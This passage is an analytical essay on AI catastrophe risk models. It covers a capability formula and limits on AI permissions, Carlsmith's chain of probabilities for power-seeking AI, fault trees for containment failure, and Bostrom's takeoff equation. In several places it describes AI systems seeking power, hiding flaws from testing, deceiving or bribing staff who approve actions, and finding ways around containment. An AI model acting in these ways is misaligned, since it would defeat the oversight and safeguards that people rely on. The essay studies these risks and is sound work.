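A superintelligent system with I = 1, K = 0.2 and C = 0.2 has a total of 0.28, barely more than the 0.24 of a system with the same knowledge and control but no intelligence. Suppose the superintelligent system then closes a fifth of the remaining gap between its knowledge and 1 every month, and does the same for its control, while the other system gains nothing. After a year, its knowledge and control are both about 0.95 and its total is 2.73, more than eleven times the other system's. The monthly rate is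 invented, but the example shows how someone who compares systems at a single moment can credit knowledge and control with an effect that intelligence produced.

The same example also supports Luuk's policy. If permissions keep control at 0.2 for the whole year, the total reaches only 0.58, and it can never pass 0.6 however much the system learns. If knowledge is kept at 0.2 instead while control grows, the total reaches 1.32. Limiting control therefore works very well in the model, as long as the limit holds against a system intelligent enough to look for ways around it.

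### Limiting intelligence or limiting access

Luuk wants governments to audit what actions any AI system with access to infrastructure can take. They would also require approval from several people, backed by physical security devices, before critical actions. Developers would keep their models in an advisory role by default. Companies that run infrastructure would store dangerous knowledge in separate compartments and add delays to critical digital actions. Developers could also restrict a model's knowledge by leaving dangerous material out of its training data.

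Much of this is ordinary computer security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends "least privilege" for AI agents, which means giving them minimal permissions and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. Permissions would apply only to a specific task, so an agent allowed to edit a database would lose that access when the task ended. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow the same rule of minimal permissions from other industries.

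*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that a system's authority should not grow automatically as its cognitive performance improves. But it warns that narrow permissions are not enough to make a system safe, because people and other software can turn its outputs into actions. If an engineer pastes code from an advice-only system straight into a live network, the system has more control than its permissions suggest.

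Other people want to limit intelligence itself. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

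Their reason, quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This is a problem for Luuk's safeguards, many of which depend on people approving actions. Requiring three signatures protects a power company if the AI deceives or bribes one employee, but gives much less protection against a plan that none of the three signers understands.

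Luuk's main argument against limiting intelligence covers both fast and slow takeoffs. In a fast takeoff, a system's intelligence would grow faster than its operators could reduce it, so they would have to contain the system in advance. In a slow takeoff, people would have time to limit its intelligence, but restrictions on control and knowledge would also have time to work. Luuk also cites Bostrom's points that a system with limited intelligence is less useful and that someone else may build one without such limits. Limiting intelligence also leaves the KC and C terms unchanged.

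The first half of the dilemma does not count against OpenAI's proposal, because a limit that labs respect before building a more capable system is itself containment in advance. The second half shows that restricting control would also work, but that is no reason to prefer it. Lost usefulness counts against both policies, since Luuk concedes that companies want systems with broad permissions and have an incentive to remove approval steps that slow them down. A rival can also ignore either kind of limit. The remaining point, about KC and C, is a good reason to restrict control whether or not anyone limits intelligence.

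Limits on intelligence also have practical weaknesses. OpenAI suggests basing them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become more capable without crossing the limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that publicly downloadable models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models overall. If the leading labs' models followed the same pattern, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could slow progress by half at most.

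The strongest objection to Luuk's policy is that every sufficiently complex system contains some flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent system would find it. Luuk accepts that restricting control would then be futile, and says the only remaining safeguard would be alignment, meaning that the system does not misuse its power. But people could also refuse to build a system intelligent enough to find such flaws, which is the case for limiting intelligence. Luuk doubts the objection, though, because the system would have to find the flaw, gain the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. How likely that is depends on how engineers have built a particular power grid or payment network, so it cannot be determined from IKC + KC + C.

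## Can the risk be found by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps?

Unlike IKC + KC + C, Luuk's chain of six conditions puts the steps towards a catastrophe in order. Other writers have built similar chains and multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get a single figure for the risk. Risk here means the probability that the catastrophe happens, not weighted by its size.

### A Drake equation for AI

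The usual model for such chains comes from astronomy. In 1961 the astrophysicist Frank Drake wrote a meeting agenda listing everything people would need to know to predict how hard it is to detect extraterrestrial life. The list included how fast stars form, what fraction of them have planets, and what fraction of those planets develop life. Multiplying the items gives the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect.

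In a 2018 letter in *Communications of the ACM*, *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Uri Kartoun asked computer scientists for a similar equation for AI. Kartoun argued that a technology's sophistication is a poor guide to its danger, since a handful of leaders had controlled vast populations with swords, rope and horses. Kartoun suggested that an equation might make the debate more scientific before AI spread everywhere. David Parnas, whose article had prompted the letter, replied that nobody had properly defined AI, and that without a definition no formula could reliably predict the risk of using it.

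Parnas's objection works well against a formula for AI in general, which would have to cover both a spam filter and a superintelligence. It is weaker against a formula that defines which systems it applies to, although the individual steps can still be worded vaguely.

The writer Rohit Krishnan proposed a nine-factor "Strange equation" in Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*:

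Scary AI = I × A1 × A2 × U1 × U2 × A3 × S × D × F

The letters stand, in order, for the probabilities that an AI is truly intelligent, has goals of its own, can act in the world, cannot be controlled, has no rivals of its own kind, has an alien morality, improves itself, deceives people, and develops fast. Multiplying them gives 0.2% if each is 50%, and 13% if each is 80%.

Krishnan's third factor mostly concerns whether an AI understands the physical world well enough to act successfully, although it sounds like access to action. Krishnan expects robots to help AI learn this. An AI that understood a power grid perfectly but had no permission to touch it would still score well on this factor.

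Krishnan treats the nine factors as independent because an AI can have one without another. It can be deceptive but controllable, for example, or improve itself slowly. But this shows only that the factors are distinct, and distinct factors can still be correlated. A person can be tall without being heavy, yet tall people are heavier on average, so multiplying the share of people who are tall by the share who are heavy would underestimate the share who are both.

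Krishnan also expects people to keep the other factors in mind as they estimate each number. That is a better defence, but it gives up the assumption of independence, because each number would then depend on the others. He also concedes, drawing on finance, that at the extremes "all correlations go to 1", so he excludes AI so intelligent that people are like dust beside it, which is close to what many people who worry about AI fear.

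After publishing his equation, Krishnan discovered that Jon Evans had written a similar one a couple of months earlier, and took this as a sign that neither of them was totally wrong. This is weak evidence, since two people who follow the same debate are likely to list similar factors. Krishnan's numbers gave a much lower risk than most other estimates, but listing the factors made him far more sympathetic to concerns about AI safety, which had seemed silly to him at first.

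### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith gives a more careful chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He avoids Parnas's objection by giving the systems in question three defining properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand fairly accurately how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

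| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
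| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains why each step might not happen. At the second step, collections of narrow systems might do the work without any of them needing to plan. At the third, ordinary testing might reveal most problems before deployment, unless the systems hid them. At the fourth, earlier and smaller accidents would give people a chance to respond. The fifth requires harm far beyond a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

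A system's access to real-world action matters mainly at the fifth step, where success depends on whether the system can hack computers, earn or steal money, take over automated factories and hire or persuade people. This access has no step of its own, so tight permissions would lower the fourth and fifth probabilities but leave the first unchanged.

The total depends heavily on the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises it from 5.1% to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to just under 2%. Carlsmith got totals from about 1% to about 40% by entering low and high estimates, and said his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. A reader who thinks the first step has already happened can set it to 100%, which raises the original 5.1% to 7.9%.

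Carlsmith gives numbers despite this instability because a phrase like "significant risk" makes it hard to see where people disagree. Two people who both put the total at 5% would want to fund different research if one chose that figure because they expect controllable systems to be easy to build and the other because they expect humanity to recover from a trillion-dollar disaster.

### What the multiplication requires

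The rule behind Carlsmith's table is the chain rule of probability. For three events it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The rule holds for any events, related or not. If the events are independent, knowing that A happened tells us nothing about B, and the separate probabilities will do. Ten independent steps with an 80% chance each have about an 11% chance of all happening.

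Steps towards an AI catastrophe probably have causes in common, which can greatly change the chance that they all happen. Suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of the ten steps has a 98% chance of happening if it is hard and a 62% chance if it is easy. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, the average of 98% and 62%. But the chance that all ten happen is 82% in the hard case and less than 1% in the easy case, which averages out at 41%.

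The chain rule gives the same 41% if the conditional probabilities are right. Once the first step has happened, the hard case looks more likely, so the second step has an 84% chance. After nine steps the hard case is almost certain, and the tenth has a 97% chance. Using 80% for all ten steps gives 11%, which is too low because it ignores how each step that happens makes the next more likely.

A link between steps can also lower the combined probability. A trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into imposing strict controls, which would make the next step less likely. If we know only that each of ten steps has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen could be anywhere from zero (if at least one step fails in every case) to 80% (if they always happen together).

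### The multiple stage fallacy

The best-known objection to these chains comes from Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance and put the chance of passing all six at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

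Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy" and gives three reasons why multiplying the probabilities of stages tends to produce estimates that are too low. People fail to imagine how much their views would change if the earlier stages happened. They overlook other ways the outcome could happen. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

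Avoiding high probabilities for individual steps can greatly lower the total. If ten steps each have a 97% chance, the total is 74%, but someone too cautious to go above 80% for any step can't get a total higher than 11%. Splitting every step in two lowers that person's limit to about 1%, even though the actual risk is the same.

Trump's success does not by itself show that Silver's forecast was wrong, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance. It says the likely mistake was implying that Trump would still have only even odds at each remaining stage after passing the first four.

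Yudkowsky's other example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, was to work. Kaufman (2016) replies in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had looked for other routes and found none that mattered. He agrees that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row. But he considers the method sound in general, and points out that companies use it all the time to predict how many people will move from one stage of a sale to the next.

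Suppose 10% of the people who see an advertisement click on it, 20% of those open an account, and 5% of those pay. The company can expect one paying customer per thousand viewers. Multiplying works here because the company measures each percentage among the people who reached the previous stage, so the figures are already conditional. Carlsmith's probabilities can't be measured this way, because nobody can count the civilisations that reached his fourth step and see how many went on to the fifth.

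There is some evidence that the method also helps with one-off events. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters used it all the time. One recollection doesn't prove much, but it counts against the idea that multiplying stages is itself a fallacy. Since the multiplication rule is a theorem, the mistakes come from the probabilities people put into it.

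Carlsmith raised much of the objection himself. He answered that using very few steps can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method does not make another method better. He also rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he had already settled on the longer version and was trying to be consistent, so the agreement is not independent evidence. Giving six steps to one group of people and three to another, then comparing their totals, would be more informative.

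### When there is more than one route

Multiplying the steps in a chain gives the probability of one route to catastrophe, and there may be others. Carlsmith describes his product as a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power. Someone without a strong incentive might still build such a system, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. He also leaves out disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

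Engineers represent alternative routes with fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and work backwards to its causes. Causes joined by "and" must all occur, while any one of the causes joined by "or" is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it can overpower humanity. Near the top are six conditions joined by "and":

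- Superintelligence is achievable through self-improvement.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Each condition can have several causes. For example, many projects could build a self-improving AI. If five projects each have an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A company that looked only at its own 20% chance would badly underestimate how likely the condition is to be met.

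Safeguards work the other way. Barrett and Baum's ways of containing an AI include building restrictions into it and having other AIs police it. If each safeguard fails half the time, independently of the other, and containment fails only when both do, the chance of failure is 25%. If both instead fail together because of the same mistaken assumption, the chance is 50%, the same as with one safeguard.

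Barrett and Baum left out numerical probabilities because many were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. The tree can still serve as a checklist of safeguards.

Separate routes to catastrophe combine the same way as the five projects. Suppose three routes each have a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 15% if no two can happen together, 14.3% if they are independent, and 5% if they always happen together. A new route therefore adds much to the total only if it could lead to catastrophe when the known ones don't.

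People can exaggerate risk by combining many possible routes to disaster, just as they can understate it by multiplying a chain of steps. A short forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, points out that slightly overestimating many routes makes the total much too high. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is just under 10%. If someone estimates each at 3% instead, the total becomes 26%. People rarely do this calculation explicitly. They are more likely to say that AI could go wrong in many ways and let listeners imagine a large number.

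### Using ranges instead of single numbers

Carlsmith's results of 1% to 40% suggest that a single figure for each step leaves out a lot of uncertainty. One response is to give every step a range, draw a value at random from each, multiply them, and repeat this thousands of times. Most of the results are low, because a low draw can shrink the product by a larger factor than a high draw can raise it. For example, six steps at 60% give 4.7%. If one step drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, but if one rises to 100%, the product is only 7.8%.

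In 2022 a health economist applied this method to a slightly adapted version of Carlsmith's steps, using the answers of 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic. About half of the simulated results were below 3%. The headline estimate was 1.6%, but the ordinary average of the same results was about 9.6%. The headline estimate is lower because it is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small probabilities much more influence.

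If the risk is 0.1% on a thousand planets and 20% on another thousand, about 201 of the 2,000 planets will suffer a catastrophe. Someone who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on therefore faces a 10% risk, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%. The 10% figure is the right one for deciding how much to spend on protection.

Using a range of probabilities for each step does not by itself lower the estimated risk, because if the values for different steps are drawn independently, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages. The ranges do show how useful it would be to learn whether our world is low-risk or high-risk, since that would tell us whether we can relax or need to do far more.

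Drawing each step's probability from a different person's answers can also lower the average risk. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps 20% and a pessimist gives each 90%. Multiplying each person's answers gives almost zero for the optimist and 53% for the pessimist, an average of 27%. If we choose one of the two people at random for each step, the average drops to 2.8%, because most of the chains now combine answers from both people. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raised the ordinary average from 9.6% to about 17%. The inputs were also weak, since the respondents had chosen to take part and interpreted some questions differently.

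The same economist later changed the structure of the model. Carlsmith's chain has no dates between now and 2070, so it cannot show whether people would learn to control AI before it caused a catastrophe. Typical survey answers put the catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a way to control AI in 2060. In a model that uses only these dates, the solution always arrives too late. When the economist let the dates vary at random, the solution sometimes arrived in time, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of the fall came from simulations in which some other disaster struck first.

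### Should governments act on these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not use such estimates at all. They find nothing that could justify one. Insurers can predict car accidents from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything similar to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, because the physics is well understood, but there is no comparable theory of how people develop and govern technology. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which varies enormously.

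They illustrate this with a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave answers so close to zero that they were barely visible on a graph. In their written reasons, the forecasters speculated a lot about what a superintelligent AI might do but gave no quantitative models.

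Forecasters' records on other questions don't show whose estimate of AI risk to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never says less than 1%. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand, yet under a common scoring rule it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which is better. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that make the forecasts.

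Their political argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and "a forecaster said 10%" is not one. They don't object to companies using such forecasts, or to forecasts of nearer events such as AI's effect on jobs. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

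A reader commenting under the essay made the obvious objection to the last claim, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. That is reasonable when only the people who take a risk bear it, but a company that builds dangerous AI would expose everyone else too.

Governments can also sometimes decide without a precise probability. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth, and that people value avoiding the catastrophe at £10 trillion. If the measure costs £1 billion, it is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, so the median AI expert and the median forecaster would both approve it, even though their estimates differ eightfold. If it costs £100 billion, the risk has to be above 10%, and only the most worried experts would approve. The case against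 using these risk estimates is therefore strongest for expensive policies, which are also the ones Narayanan and Kapoor most want to stop.

Another difficulty is that most estimates already include some response to the danger. Carlsmith's fourth step, for example, allows for people reacting to early accidents. If a government did nothing because the total was low, it would cancel reactions that the total already included. To judge a policy, the government needs two estimates, one with the policy and one without.

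The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models tells developers to model severe risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says there is no agreement on what those methods are. The paper discusses a 1975 American study that estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear reactor failure by breaking it into smaller events. That method works less well for AI, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail but not the ways a general-purpose AI might.

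Jackson and colleagues focus on narrower dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and help with making weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control. One method they compare uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing which events affect which others. The networks allow for links between steps, and analysts can update them with results from safety tests or real incidents. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, because there may be evidence about a single step of a cyberattack even though there is none about extinction. But Jackson and colleagues accept that experts find it hard to give reliable probabilities for the remaining steps.

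Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can help in judging the effect of a change, even when the numbers are unreliable. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of entering a power company's network, then a 50% chance of getting an administrator's password, then a 20% chance of reaching the equipment. The total is 4%. If tests show that an AI assistant raises the last figure to 60%, the total becomes 12%. If the true values of the first two figures were half as large, the assistant would raise the risk from 1% to 3%, which is still triple. However, if the attacker also has a 10% chance of success by a separate route, and the two routes never both succeed, the assistant raises the original total from 14% to 22%, an increase of about 57%.

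## How does Bostrom's equation get from effort and difficulty to takeoff speed?

Krishnan's chain of probabilities has a factor for AI developing fast, but it gives no way to work out how fast. For that, most writers start from an equation that Bostrom gives in *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom's equation is dI/dt = O/R. The variable I corresponds to capability, A, in dA/dt = kA^p. Unlike the I in Luuk's formula, it has no upper limit.

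Optimization power is the design effort spent making a system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour from an expert counts for more than an hour from a novice. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, measured by how much of that effort each extra point of intelligence takes. If a project applies 100 units of effort a month and each point takes 10 units, the system gains 10 points a month.

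The effort comes from the system, from the project building it, and from the rest of the world, for example through better chips. The "crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system contributes more than the other two combined. Suppose people inside and outside the project supply 100 units of effort a month. If the system supplies 10, doubling its contribution raises the total from 110 to 120, or 9%. If it supplies 1,000, doubling that raises the total from 1,100 to 2,100, or 91%. Past the crossover, each gain in intelligence therefore greatly increases the effort that goes into the next one.

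Ordinary companies are a long way from this point. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, they save 0.05% of their time, and Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast.

### Three growth curves from one equation

Suppose a system's intelligence starts at 100 points, effort at 100 units a month, and recalcitrance at 10 units of effort per point. The system gains 10 points a month at first. Its later growth depends on how effort and recalcitrance change.

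If neither changes, growth is a straight line, and the system reaches 100 + 10t after t months.

If the system does all the work of improving itself and puts its whole intelligence into it, effort (O) equals intelligence (I). With recalcitrance still at 10, dI/dt = I/10, so intelligence grows each month at a rate of a tenth of its current level. Starting from 100, this gives I = 100e^(t/10), where e is about 2.718. Intelligence grows exponentially, doubling every 6.9 months.

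If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1,000/I, it is still 10 at the start but only 5 once the system reaches 200. Dividing I by 1,000/I gives dI/dt = I²/1,000, which means that 1/I falls by 0.001 every month. It starts at 0.01, so it reaches zero after ten months, when I becomes infinite. The first doubling takes 5 months, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25.

| Month | Constant effort, constant recalcitrance | Effort equal to I, constant recalcitrance | Effort equal to I, recalcitrance falling as 1/I |
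|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 130 | 135 | 143 |
| 6 | 160 | 182 | 250 |
| 9 | 190 | 246 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 220 | 332 | infinite since month 10 |

These curves have growth exponents of 0, 1 and 2. Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, points out that the cases in between follow the same rule. If recalcitrance rises as the square root of intelligence, the exponent is ½, and the system reaches 256 after a year. If recalcitrance rises in direct proportion to intelligence, it cancels the growing effort, and the system still gains only 10 points a month.

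### Checking the eighteen-month example

Bostrom illustrates the equation with a system whose capacity, I, doubles every 18 months while people supply a constant effort, c. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives dI/dt = cI. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals c, which doubles the total. From then on he counts both contributions, which gives dI/dt = (c + I)I.

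The solution is I/(c + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18), where t is the number of months since the crossover. The right side reaches 1 at 18 months, and the left side approaches 1 only as I goes to infinity, so I becomes infinite at 18 months, as Bostrom says. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, also as he says, and the next two take 4.7 and 2.7. His only error is a small one. He puts a thousandfold gain at 17.9 months, when the equation gives about 260-fold and reaches a thousandfold some two days later.

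This speed also depends on how recalcitrance changes after the crossover. The next table varies only that and keeps the example the same up to the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| Keeps falling as 1/I | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 2,150 years |

Bostrom says many other curves are possible, and claims only that the feedback tends to make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. The table is consistent with that claim, but it also means that an argument for a takeoff lasting months has to be mainly about recalcitrance.

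### Why recalcitrance might be low

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low around human level for several reasons. The project could buy more computers, and if its program ran on a single PC, a million dollars could increase its computing power by a factor of thousands. Custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred. A system that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could master the Library of Congress within weeks. Programmers might also be missing one key insight that, once found, would take the system from below human level to far above it.

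Most of these gains can happen only once. After a system has learned what is in the Library of Congress, it can't gain that knowledge again, and once it has custom chips it needs better ones to improve further. The project can keep buying computers, but each tenfold increase costs about ten times as much as the last. Only continuing progress in chips and algorithms could keep recalcitrance low for long. In the exponential example above, a single tenfold gain puts the system 23 months ahead of schedule, but it still doubles every 6.9 months afterwards. A one-off gain has a larger effect if it carries the system past the crossover.

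Developers may also use up some of the gains before a system reaches human level. In 2014, a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why anyone would have a human-level system that could read very fast but had not already read most of the internet. Developers now do train language models on vast amounts of web text from the start. Bostrom also allows that the first human-level system might need supercomputers that are expensive to scale up.

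Other arguments in the book show only that people might overestimate recalcitrance. Suppose a system answers questions with specialised tricks because its general reasoning, though improving, still gives worse answers. Its performance stays flat, so it looks hard to improve, until its general reasoning overtakes the tricks and performance starts to climb. The example is a good reason not to assume that a system with flat performance is hard to improve, but it doesn't show that general reasoning is easy to improve.

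Bostrom also expects effort to rise, which could make takeoff fast even if recalcitrance rose slightly. A promising system would first attract researchers and money, and later supply most of the effort to improve itself. Human effort can grow only so much, since a project that already employs a tenth of the world's suitable researchers can expand at most tenfold. The same reader objected that promising technologies often attract more effort without going on to supply most of their own improvement, and that Bostrom never estimates how far away the crossover is.

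### Returns on reinvested thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the problem as one of investment. An AI system invests its thinking in better algorithms or faster computers, which give it more or better thinking to reinvest. The outcome depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

Bostrom introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. Similarly, suppose an AI system's first round of self-improvement gains 10 points. If each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total never passes 20. If each round gains 10% more than the one before,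 20 rounds add 573 points, and if each gains twice as much as the one before, they add more than ten million.

Takeoff speed also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. The Chicago reactor's multiplication factor was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerged late. If the reaction hadn't needed those late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same factor. An AI system that improves by rewriting its own code could likewise grow much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories, even if each round brings the same return.

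Yudkowsky expects high returns, partly because of human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He infers that if fairly steady outside pressure kept producing large gains, recalcitrance can't have been rising steeply, and a mind that supplied its own pressure should improve at an accelerating rate. He makes a similar argument from computing speed, using Solomonoff's example in which the first doubling takes 18 months and all the doublings together take 36. He relies on this argument less because he expects better algorithms to matter more than speed.

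The evolutionary argument has a weakness that he discusses at length. People may have outdone chimpanzees mainly because language let them accumulate knowledge, which would be another one-off gain. He replies that people may have barely begun to benefit from sharing knowledge, since they can't copy a skill from one brain to another as AI systems might. Both views fit the evidence, because only one species has made the transition. Also, what was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers, or the reverse.

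### Does the equation explain anything?

*What is optimization power, formally?*, a post on a forum about rationality and AI, objects that Bostrom's book defines optimization power only through its relation to recalcitrance and the rate of change. This is slightly unfair, because "quality-weighted design effort" is a rough definition. But Bostrom gives no unit for quality, and he suggests finding recalcitrance by comparing the effort with the progress it produces. Suppose 100 researchers raise a system's score by 10 points in one year and by 5 the next. Recalcitrance may have doubled, or the quality of the researchers' work may have halved, and the equation can't show which.

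Electrical resistance is also just a ratio, voltage divided by current. It is useful because engineers can measure voltage and current separately, and because a wire's resistance stays much the same at different voltages. Bostrom's equation could become useful in the same way if researchers measured effort independently, for example in working hours and computing power, and found a regular pattern in how recalcitrance changes. Economists who study the returns to research attempt something similar.

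Yudkowsky imagines a critic who objects that people can count transistors but "difficulty" is a made-up quantity. He answers that minds running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and hardly anyone would expect them to need another 18 months to design the next chip. This is a convincing reason not to extrapolate old trends by calendar time once AI does the research, but it gives little indication of how difficult the next chip would be. Yudkowsky therefore wants each side to write down its growth curves and specify which historical observations would refute them.

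In the equation, growth accelerates whenever effort rises faster than recalcitrance, so takeoff could be fast even if improvements get harder. A self-improving system won't necessarily explode, though, because recalcitrance may rise as fast as effort. The equation doesn't show which will happen. Without separate evidence about recalcitrance, "takeoff will be fast because recalcitrance will be low" means little more than "AI will improve quickly because it will be easy to improve".

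### Can a system improve without outside help?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks for such evidence in one part of intelligence, the ability to predict. He wrongly says Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom does, and compares research to a jigsaw puzzle that gets harder after the edges are done and easier again near the end. But Benthall's argument about prediction doesn't depend on that mistake.

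Benthall models an ideal predictor that gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, and revises it as data comes in. Such a system could improve its accuracy, its speed, its prior or its data. Its calculations can at best be exact, and its hardware limits how fast they run. It can't intelligently choose a better prior without learning from data, which it has to get from the world. Benthall concludes that a system that only rewrites its own code will soon meet very high recalcitrance, and that its real limits are hardware and data.

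The point about data is sound. After 100 tosses of a coin, even a perfect reasoner's estimate of how often it lands heads will typically be off by about five percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 tosses. But a system may start far below the limit set by its data and have a lot of room to improve. Calculating exactly what a perfect reasoner would conclude is far too slow for most real problems, so actual systems approximate, which leaves room for better algorithms. Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, with about a fifth of the computing power. On the usual rating scale, a lead of that size means winning roughly 95% of the available points. Chess needs no data beyond the rules, whereas a system trying to cure a disease would have to wait for experiments.

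If Benthall is right about hardware and data, a system's ability to act in the world affects takeoff speed as well as how much harm the system can do. A system that can spend money, rent computers and run a laboratory would face lower recalcitrance than an identical system on an isolated machine. Benthall wants policymakers to worry less about runaway self-improvement and more about who can collect and store data.

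Hoffman works out how a system with that kind of access would divide its effort between writing better software for itself and doing paid work to buy hardware. He sets intelligence equal to S^α × H^β, where S is software, H is hardware, and the powers α and β show how much each contributes. The system improves fastest if it devotes a share α/(α + β) of its effort to software. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, it should devote two thirds of its effort to its own code and a third to earning money. Growth is slower than exponential if the two powers add up to less than 1, exponential if they add up to 1, and singular (reaching infinity in a finite time) if they add up to more.

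The division matters because self-improvement lets one project leave all the others behind only if it is the fastest route. If most gains come from hardware that anyone can buy, the leading project depends on the wider economy and its rivals can keep up, but its lead can grow if most gains come from software it keeps secret. Hoffman chose the model's form for simplicity and doesn't estimate the powers from data. In his model, the project's purchases also don't affect hardware prices, which Bostrom expects to rise as AI systems occupy more of the world's computers.

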